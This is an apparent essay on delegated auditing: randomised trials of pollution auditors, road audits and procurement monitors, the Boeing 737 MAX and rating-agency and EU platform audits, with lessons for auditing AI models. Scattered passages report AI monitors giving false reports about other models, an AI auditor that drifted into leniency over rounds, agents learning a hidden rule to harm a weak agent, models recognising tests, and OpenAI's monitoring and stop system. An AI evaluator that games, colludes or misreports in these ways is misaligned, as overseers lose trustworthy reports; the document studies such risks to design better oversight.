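Experts disagree about some audit questions, such as whether a developer's plan to reduce a risk is any good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make judgements of this kind. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals that a model had written, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers' scores supported that researcher's choice an estimated 77 per cent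 of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice 60 per cent of the time, and the other models did about as well as chance. At its lowest reasoning effort, Fable 5 scored 48 per cent.

The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank them, but it does show why they fail. Some models changed their stated probability by as much as 25 points when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals. Models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Leaving the question out improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. An AI evaluator that makes this mistake might approve a safety plan because the plan addresses every heading in the board's request.

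The human judgements were also hardly reliable, except for those held with strong confidence after discussion. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of colleagues outside the pair 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, the figure was 49 per cent for all judgements but 68 per cent for those held with strong confidence. Discussion therefore didn't improve the average judgement, but it seems to have made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. A board that receives soft information from a panel should ask each member how sure they are and give almost no weight to the unsure answers.

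Models acting as monitors sometimes give false reports about other models, so skill is not the only concern. In audits, a particular worry is that a model would protect its own developer. *How good are slop vestigators*, the study of the wiki incident, found no statistically significant sign that any model did this. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the swarm came from an AI company's internal systems, but they were also reluctant when the logs were altered to point to Anthropic instead. This reluctance matters to a principal even if loyalty does not explain it, because an auditor that rarely names an AI company is a poor choice for finding out whether one was responsible.

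### What short tests leave out

The evaluators in these experiments had little to gain from a mild report, because no developer offered them a bribe or decided whether to rehire them. The experiments therefore measure how much evaluators can find, but provide little evidence about whether they would keep looking and reporting honestly over years of work for the same client. Training can also change an evaluator's behaviour. In the solver-auditor experiment, the auditor almost stopped challenging programs only after dozens of rounds, so a test at the start would have missed the change.

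*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) shows how a safeguard can pass a short test and then wear off. In the experiment, which was not about auditing, three AI agents each held some resources and had to contribute enough between them to reach a shared target. If they fell short, a rule eliminated one of them. When the rule stated that the poorest agent would be eliminated, agents based on GPT-5.1 sacrificed that agent in 81 per cent of one-round games. When the wording didn't identify which agent would be eliminated, the figure fell to 22 per cent, although the payoffs were the same.

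Over repeated rounds, the agents worked out the hidden rule by watching who was eliminated and began to target the poorest agent again, so hiding the rule only delayed the harm. A principal that keeps secret how it chooses follow-up audits could face a similar problem, since evaluators who see enough of its choices may learn when a careless report is unlikely to be audited. Chen also found that the safest rule for one group of models could be among the worst for another, so a principal that replaces its AI evaluators with a newer model should test its rules again over many rounds.

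## Field experiments with human auditors and inspectors

In the experiments with AI auditors, no evaluator stood to lose a client by reporting a flaw. Economists have run randomised trials with environmental auditors, pollution inspectors, village officials and government buyers, who do face pressures of this kind. None of these trials involved AI, but each changed something that a principal could also change in an AI audit, such as who pays the evaluator or who chooses where to look.

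### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

Since 1996, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the plant's emissions. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

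Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
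- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

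The colleges also took measurements at plants under the old system and found that the auditors' reports were very inaccurate. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, between three-quarters of it and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range.

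Across all pollutants, auditors' readings under the old system were 29 percentage points more likely to show compliance than the colleges' readings. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. At least part of the improvement therefore came from firms changing their behaviour rather than from more honest firms joining the scheme.

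About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and often remained above the limit.

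The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. When its own inspectors found such a plant, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 70 per cent for readings more than ten times the limit.

The trial can't show how much each part of the system contributed, because every treated plant received all the parts and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would do little alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, plants would choose whom to hire, so auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

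Pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest of the treatment, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at treated plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began, with no such jump at the other plants. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, since something else could have changed for the treated plants at the same time.

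The researchers tentatively estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they did not count all the costs of reducing pollution. They also warn that the effect might shrink over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. The same concern applies to Kofman and Lawarree's model of follow-up audits, in which the second evaluator can take bribes too.

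### Inspectors who choose where to look

The Gujarat regulator also sent its own inspectors to plants and largely chose which ones to visit. Assigning inspections at random would stop officials from sparing plants they favoured, but it would also waste visits on clean plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied this trade-off by doubling the inspection rate for a random group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random but kept its discretion over the others.

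Compliance rose only slightly, although Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that treated plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking the standards. The extra inspections were less likely to reach extreme polluters, which bore most of the cost of regulation. Using data on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues estimated in 2014 that an average inspection in the treated group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group.

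These results could mean that inspections have little effect at any plant, or that the extra ones went to the wrong plants. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a model in which the regulator has a rough idea of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. The experiment helped them estimate the model because it included visits that did not depend on the regulator's beliefs. They then simulated the same number of inspections under each method of choosing plants.

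In simulations, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections the regulator assigned at its discretion reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could receive ten.

The researchers also concluded that the regulator knew little about how much plants polluted, which seems hard to reconcile with such a large benefit. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose one plant in ten is very dirty, and an inspection reduces pollution by 11 units at a very dirty plant and by 1 unit elsewhere. A random inspection then achieves

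0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2

units on average. If half of the regulator's chosen inspections reach very dirty plants, they achieve 6 units on average, three times as much, even though the regulator picks the wrong plant half the time. Better information would increase the benefit further, and the researchers found that better monitoring would indeed reduce emissions.

The threefold difference comes from a model and depends on the assumption that the regulator is trying to reduce pollution. If inspectors chose plants based on the bribes they were offered, their discretion would be worth much less.

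Random assignment had very different effects in the two Gujarat trials. In the audit trial, it stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, a choice they had used to buy favourable reports. In the inspection trial, it sent the extra visits to plants without regard to what the regulator knew about them. A principal worried about collusion should therefore be more willing to randomise who evaluates a system than what the evaluator examines.

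### Certain audits and village monitoring

A principal can also rely on monitoring by people who are close to a project and would benefit from its success. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared this approach with central auditing in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived or for work that villagers had done without pay.

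The government's audit agency normally audited about 4 per cent of these projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors were certain to audit the project and would read the findings aloud at a public meeting.

Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent with what its road should have cost. The difference was the village's missing spending. To calculate what a road should have cost, Olken had engineers dig samples from the finished road to estimate how much material the builders had used, and took local prices and wages from other surveys. Because some sand and gravel is always lost during construction, Olken also built four short test roads to measure the loss without theft.

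The share of spending on the road that was missing was 27.7 per cent in villages not promised an audit and 19.2 per cent in villages promised one. Olken's estimates of the reduction vary with the statistical method. Most are close to 8 or 9 percentage points, but one is only 4.8. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, since villages that auditors visited only after construction did about as well as those they also visited during it.

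Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors found a problem in 90 per cent of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or a breach of procedure, which would not prove theft in court. Audits seemed to work best where voters rather than courts could punish officials. In audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent.

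Officials may have found other ways to benefit. The auditors didn't check who had worked on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it in audited villages than elsewhere. Olken sees this as suggestive evidence that nepotism replaced some of the theft, though the relatives might have been reliable workers.

To test village monitoring, Olken sent out 300 or 500 invitations per village to the meetings at which officials had to account for the money. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, and enumerators read out a summary of the replies. The invitations increased attendance by about 40 per cent, and people were more likely to discuss corruption. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

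One reason was that villagers had an incentive to leave the monitoring to others. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no clear effect on missing materials, which accounted for much more of the budget. A worker who exposes stolen wages may get the money back, but one who exposes missing gravel shares the benefit of a better road with about 2,500 other adults. Villagers seemed to know at least as much about the materials as about the wages, since their suspicions of corruption tracked inflated prices for materials but were almost unrelated to missing wages.

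Local elites also interfered with the monitoring. When schools sent the comment forms home with children, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, although some of these estimates are not statistically significant. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed out the forms. These forms came back more favourable, even though more money was missing in those villages, probably because the heads had given them to people who supported the project.

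Central audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468, so they paid for themselves even before counting the benefits of a longer-lasting road. However, each village went through the audit process only once. Olken warns that officials could learn to bribe auditors they met repeatedly and suggests rotating auditors or combining fewer audits with heavier punishments.

### Buyers and the supervisors who approve their purchases

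The Indonesian auditors reported on roads but did not have to approve each purchase, so they could not delay construction. Supervisors whose approval is required can cause problems themselves. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) studied such supervisors with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, in *The allocation of authority in organizations*. The study covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought everyday supplies for public offices. Each officer knew the most about local sellers and how hard he had bargained with them, but he needed a government monitor to approve his purchases.

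The researchers gave some officers more autonomy, others a bonus for good performance, and others both. The autonomy treatment shifted formal authority from the monitors toward the officers, who had the information, partly by letting them spend some cash without prior approval.

Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by 9 per cent, without reducing the quality of what they bought. Bonuses had little effect on average. But both results depended heavily on whether the monitor approved purchases promptly or tended to hold them up until the end of the financial year.

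Autonomy saved the most money where the monitor caused delays, while bonuses worked only where the monitor was prompt. A likely explanation is that sellers charge more when they expect to wait for their money, so an officer with a slow monitor can't get a good price however hard he tries. Autonomy lets him bypass the monitor, which a bonus does not. With a prompt monitor, the main obstacle is the officer's lack of effort, so a bonus helps and more autonomy makes less difference.

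A principal deciding whether to delegate therefore needs to consider the supervisor's behavior as well as the officer's. For example, if a company's evaluators need approval from a committee that meets once a month, paying the evaluators more to find flaws may achieve little until the committee acts faster or gives up some control.

### What carries over to AI audits

| Trial | Who looked | Who decided | Who paid | What the principal could not see | What worked |
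|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Private auditors, with colleges re-checking them | The regulator | A central pool instead of the plant | True emissions, and whether auditors had measured them | The whole package |
| Gujarat inspections | The regulator's inspectors | The regulator, except over where the extra visits went | The regulator | Which plants polluted most | Visits the regulator chose |
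| Indonesian roads | Government auditors or villagers | Project officials and village meetings | The road programme, for the audits | The materials and labour that went into the road | Certain audits |
| Punjab purchasing | Government monitors | Officers, over more of their purchases | The government | The officer's effort and the best available price | Autonomy under slow monitors, bonuses under prompt ones |

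In three of the trials, researchers could find out the truth at a reasonable cost by measuring the pollution again, digging up part of the road or comparing the prices of similar supplies. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. If an evaluator reports that a model passed 380 of 400 fixed tests, someone else can run the same tests on a saved copy of the model. The comparison may be more exact than in Gujarat, where a plant's emissions could change between the audit and the re-check. Re-checks should therefore work well against evaluators who invent their results.

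They work less well against evaluators who don't look hard enough. A clean report on a dangerous capability means that a search found nothing, and checking it requires another search, which may also fail. Suppose one system in ten has a dangerous flaw. A careful evaluator misses it 30 per cent of the time, a careless one misses it 80 per cent of the time, and a re-check finds it 70 per cent of the time. If the principal re-checks one clean report in five, carelessness increases the chance of exposure by only

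0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.007.

To deter carelessness, the penalty has to be about 143 times what the evaluator saves by being careless. At the same rate of re-checking, a penalty of five times the saving would be enough if every re-check exposed an invented result. A careful evaluator would also incur the larger penalty in about four audits in a thousand, because careful evaluators miss flaws too. Limited liability could make a penalty that large impossible to collect.

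The principal could instead plant flaws for the evaluator to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, proposed by David Rahman in 2012, in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. They did not need to do this in Gujarat, because pollution already varied unpredictably. If a principal planted a flaw in one system in five, carelessness would increase the chance of exposure by 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percentage points, and a penalty of ten times the saving would be enough to deter it. But the principal would need access to the model to plant the flaw, and could only plant kinds of flaw it already knew about. An evaluator might learn to find those and overlook others.

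Announced tests also weaken both pollution audits and AI audits. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls that day and turn them off afterwards. Unannounced re-checks solve this problem for a factory, but not for an AI system that recognises a test from its content.

Random assignment requires enough evaluators to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the trial, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. Frontier AI has fewer evaluators, and they may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, so frequent rotation would take up a lot of their time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and the same reasoning applies to AI evaluators.

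Central payment, as in proposals to pay AI auditors from a common fund, may be easier to adopt because it needs fewer evaluators. But the Gujarat trial did not test central payment alone, and a developer that still chooses its evaluators can keep choosing lenient ones even if it no longer pays them.

Discretion may also be less valuable in AI auditing. Gujarat's regulator could return to the same plants year after year, so a plant's record helped it decide where to go next. A new model may fail in ways its predecessors did not, which would make an experienced evaluator's hunches less useful. A principal could check this by assigning a small share of the testing time at random and comparing the problems found in those tests with the problems found in tests the evaluators chose. The random tests would also cover areas that evaluators tend to ignore.

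The Punjab result is the hardest to apply to release decisions. The researchers could see within the trial whether autonomy had led officers to waste money, because they could compare prices. If a board lets its safety team approve releases without review, a reckless decision may look the same as a sound one until something goes wrong. Autonomy is easier to justify for decisions the board can reverse or check afterwards, such as which tests to run and how much computing power to buy for them.

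## The record of delegated auditing in other industries

Researchers in the Gujarat and Indonesian trials could isolate the effect of the rules because they assigned them at random. Nobody did this for aircraft makers, credit rating agencies or online platforms. Regulators in these industries had reasons to delegate, such as the complexity of the products, and complex products are also more likely to fail in unforeseen ways, so when a delegated audit fails there, a central one might have failed too. But these industries show how evaluators behave over years of work for the same client, which short trials can't.

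### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Before a new type of aircraft can enter service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that its design meets the safety rules. The FAA lets approved companies do part of this work on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit of employees runs tests, approves designs and signs certificates within limits the FAA sets. The FAA (2026) describes the unit as an independent group within the company, and its members legally represent the regulator, but Boeing, the developer whose designs they evaluate, employs and pays them.

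The FAA delegates to Boeing because the company has the technical knowledge. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that favours delegation, reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The FAA has usually assigned fewer than 100 of its engineers to Boeing. It therefore has to choose which parts of an aircraft to examine closely, and it relies on Boeing for much of the information it needs to choose well.

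Delegated auditing went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines could make it unstable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. A fault in a single sensor could wrongly trigger the software, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

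The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing had given the FAA only limited information about MCAS and had not fully disclosed changes to it, so officials concentrated on other features of the aircraft (Insurance Journal, 2020). In a 2021 audit, the OIG added that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Columbian reports that the FAA began asking detailed questions in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the aircraft entered service. FAA managers were still reviewing the resulting report when the second aircraft crashed.

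The 2021 audit also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its independence, and Claims Journal (2020) notes that the inspector general had already asked whether its members faced undue pressure. But more independence might not have been enough. The FAA's report concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. The FAA would have had the same problem if it had kept the decision and read the same document. The House committee also found that Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it. An AI developer's safeguards could be equally hard to audit if no single employee knows how they interact.

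Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical functions without a command from the pilot, a rule that would have applied to MCAS. The FAA can't delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work.

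The 2021 audit also found that FAA guidance did not properly cover new technology in existing aircraft models. The MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The inspector general's office still lists its recommendation to update the relevant rule as open. Giving new tools to an AI model that has already passed an audit raises the same question of how much to test again.

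### Giving the authority back

The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate and matches the approved design. It did this for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults.

According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return the authority in August 2023. The inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria for doing so and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. The attempt stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024.

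The next attempt produced better evidence. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality whether it or Boeing had issued the certificates. It returned the task to Boeing in full on 20 July 2026 but continued its own production-line inspections.

Alternating certification between the FAA and Boeing was close to an experiment, because the calendar decided who certified each aircraft. The comparison would have meant little if Boeing had kept the easy cases for itself. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so the results don't show how carefully Boeing will certify aircraft once the alternation ends.

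They also do not cover delegating the approval of designs. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector who checked a finished MAX against that design would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, an evaluator can confirm that an AI company released the exact model it tested, with the safeguards it promised, without learning whether the tests missed a dangerous flaw.

### Rating agencies paid by the borrowers they rate

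An outside evaluator can also depend on the company it evaluates, if that company pays its fee. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, provide unusually good evidence on this because they switched from charging investors to charging borrowers. Moody's made the change in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds in a 2012 study. When only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where it had the most to gain from pleasing the borrower.

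Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a change in the economy is an unlikely explanation. S&P could have relaxed its standards in 1974 for some other reason, but then it would probably have raised its ratings on other bonds too. The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before.

Credit rating agencies later gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008. In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to set up an Office of Credit Ratings to examine the agencies every year. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain complex securities, much as researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat, but the final law only ordered a study of the proposal. The new office can punish bad conduct, but the agencies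 still have a commercial reason to be lenient because borrowers continued to choose and pay them.

### Audits of online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest existing system to a compulsory audit of AI models. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, many of which use algorithms to decide what people see, must undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the article that requires this.

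The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The platform hires the auditor and itself checks that the auditor is independent and meets the other legal conditions. It must then give the auditor all the data the audit requires and access to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. The auditor's conclusion on each legal obligation can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The Commission can investigate and fine platforms, but it depends on an auditor the platform selected.

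Auditors made little use of this access in the first reports, which came out in late 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that they mostly reviewed procedures and did little testing. The accounting firm EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements elsewhere. The Commission's rules allow this because they require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks tests are necessary, so an auditor that raises no doubts can avoid the most expensive work.

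Auditors also let platforms define what counted as compliance. Meta's contract with EY ruled out legal interpretation, so EY's audit criteria for Facebook repeated the text of the law and added any definitions Meta had. For example, the law requires action against users who "frequently" post illegal content, which Meta defined as at least seven violations in a year.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares how auditors tested YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok against the same rules. One rule bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. EY reported that it had validated YouTube's way of telling minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures. For Facebook, it accepted the age users stated. EY gave both platforms positive conclusions.

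KPMG was more open about what it couldn't establish, saying it lacked the evidence to determine whether TikTok's recommendations had responded properly to users' choices throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones based on unsupported claims. They compared only four reports and could not see the confidential annexes. But if the pattern is general, an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to say less about what it could not test.

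The largest gaps were in areas the Commission was already investigating, so it received no independent opinion on the matters it suspected most. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, arguing that the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel replies that the law contains no such exception, and that audits should be especially relevant in such cases. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

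### Platforms that change their auditor

Three large accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The social network X hired FTI Consulting, which did give conclusions on matters under investigation. FTI was also the only auditor to find that a platform had failed to assess and reduce the wider risks of its service, such as harm to public debate. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these risks and replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

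*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes outcomes that fit this story less well. In the third round of reports, FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. FTI also audited the marketplace AliExpress, which KPMG had audited in the first round, and concluded that AliExpress had not shown its measures against illegal and unsafe products to be effective enough. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its platform as very low. Some platforms therefore hire or keep critical auditors, even though the law lets them choose their auditors. However, auditors have continued to refuse to judge matters under investigation. Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the retailer Shein for this reason.

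Published counts of audit results are hard to interpret. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11 per cent in the first round to 6 per cent in the second. Platforms may have improved, or auditors, including KPMG itself, may have become more lenient. Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, because a negative conclusion on any single obligation is enough to cause one. If each of 50 obligations independently had a 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, only about 5 per cent of services (0.94⁵⁰) would avoid a negative opinion. When most services receive a negative opinion, it gives a regulator little help in deciding which of them to investigate.

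Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithms show them. For example, an auditor could set up accounts that behave like those of teenagers and look for targeted advertisements. The Commission could use the same method to check an auditor's work without relying on the platform's records.

### Dividing the work between public and private auditors

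Governments can use different kinds of auditor for different tasks. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* to work out which parts of an AI audit a public body should do itself. They started with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, kept those with especially fast innovation, measured by patents, and picked a typical product or security system from each. One of the regimes is the EU's Digital Services Act. The other eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

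Public bodies generally did more of the auditing when few companies dominated the market and when the audit was more critical. Stein and colleagues call an audit critical if failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the company's claims are expensive to check, or the information is sensitive. They turned this pattern into three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A highly critical one needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
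2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. If there are many audits and little sensitive information, private firms may be better placed.
3. Choose auditors whose strengths match these needs, separately for developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it.

For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit a company's governance and security and run standard tests using ordinary access to the model.

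The study describes who audits in each industry, but it doesn't measure whether the audits work. If aviation and nuclear regulators have divided the work badly, following the three steps would repeat their mistake. The categories also hide some delegation. Aviation counts as a regime with heavy public involvement, although Boeing's own employees do much of the certification.

Stein and colleagues estimated how many people a public AI auditor would need by taking the number of public staff who do similar work in other industries and scaling it to a US AI industry with $25 billion in revenue.

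| Regime | Public staff on auditing | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Company accounts | 2 | Fewer than 30 |

They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI remains as critical and concentrated as the industries at the top of the table. They also estimate the work each test would require. Within a few years, expert attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour from a single model could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month.

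Stein and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are rough. At aviation's rate, an AI industry with revenue of $100 billion would need about 2,900 public auditors, even if it released no more models than before. The figure for company accounts is low because it counts only two SEC officials, who handle appointments to a separate accounting oversight board and approve its budget. It leaves out the inspectors who work for that board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

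Two of the nine regimes have produced important evidence since the study. The study's account of online platforms relied on the text of the DSA because the first audit reports had not yet come out. Those reports suggest that public oversight of private auditors is weak if the audited company chooses the auditor and sets the pass mark.

The FAA returned a task to Boeing only after doing it itself for years. Stein and colleagues observed a similar pattern in several industries, where public bodies first learned from direct access to information and later left more of the auditing to private firms. Governments could do the same with AI, running the early evaluations themselves and delegating later ones once they know what a thorough evaluation looks like.

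### What investigations of failures leave out

The House committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records on the 737 MAX. Nobody examines an aircraft that closely if Boeing's employees certify it and it never crashes. The 2021 audit itself noted that the FAA had historically maintained an excellent safety record, and the FAA was delegating certification work during that time.

Suppose a regulator delegates 90 of 100 certifications, and one in ten goes wrong whoever does the work. Nine of the ten failures will involve delegation, even though delegation is no riskier. An investigation can explain how a particular piece of information failed to reach the regulator, as the inspector general's did for MCAS, but not how often this happens or whether it would happen less often under central control. The DSA record is more complete in one respect, because platforms have to publish their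 audits whatever the result, but nobody knows how many violations the auditors missed.

Central regulators also fail at tests they run themselves. Before the MAX could fly again, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS malfunctioned. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded after a 20-month investigation that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests. It also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. A board that takes testing back from an outside evaluator must therefore still prevent the developer from influencing the board's staff.

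## How frontier AI companies are audited in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when to release a model, and they choose most of the people who check their work. Their own staff and AI monitors do most of the checking. Outside evaluators see what the company agrees to show them, and government institutes test some models under voluntary agreements. The terms that outside evaluators have published don't let them stop a release.

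### Who decides inside the companies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI admitted these rules were outdated and said it was rewriting them.

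OpenAI has since tied more of its decisions to written evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that researchers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, but OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) requires a model to pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. OpenAI both writes the safety case and judges whether it is good enough.

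OpenAI enforces some of these rules through software. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that tracks every research job. Before a model produces any output, the software running it checks with Control Room, which withholds permission if someone has stopped the job. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that OpenAI built the control into its shared infrastructure, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

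AI models do most of the monitoring at OpenAI. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record to decide whether a person should step in. The Insider adds that a monitor can also tell Control Room to stop a job. OpenAI has therefore delegated one decision, whether to halt a job, to an AI evaluator, and people decide what to do next.

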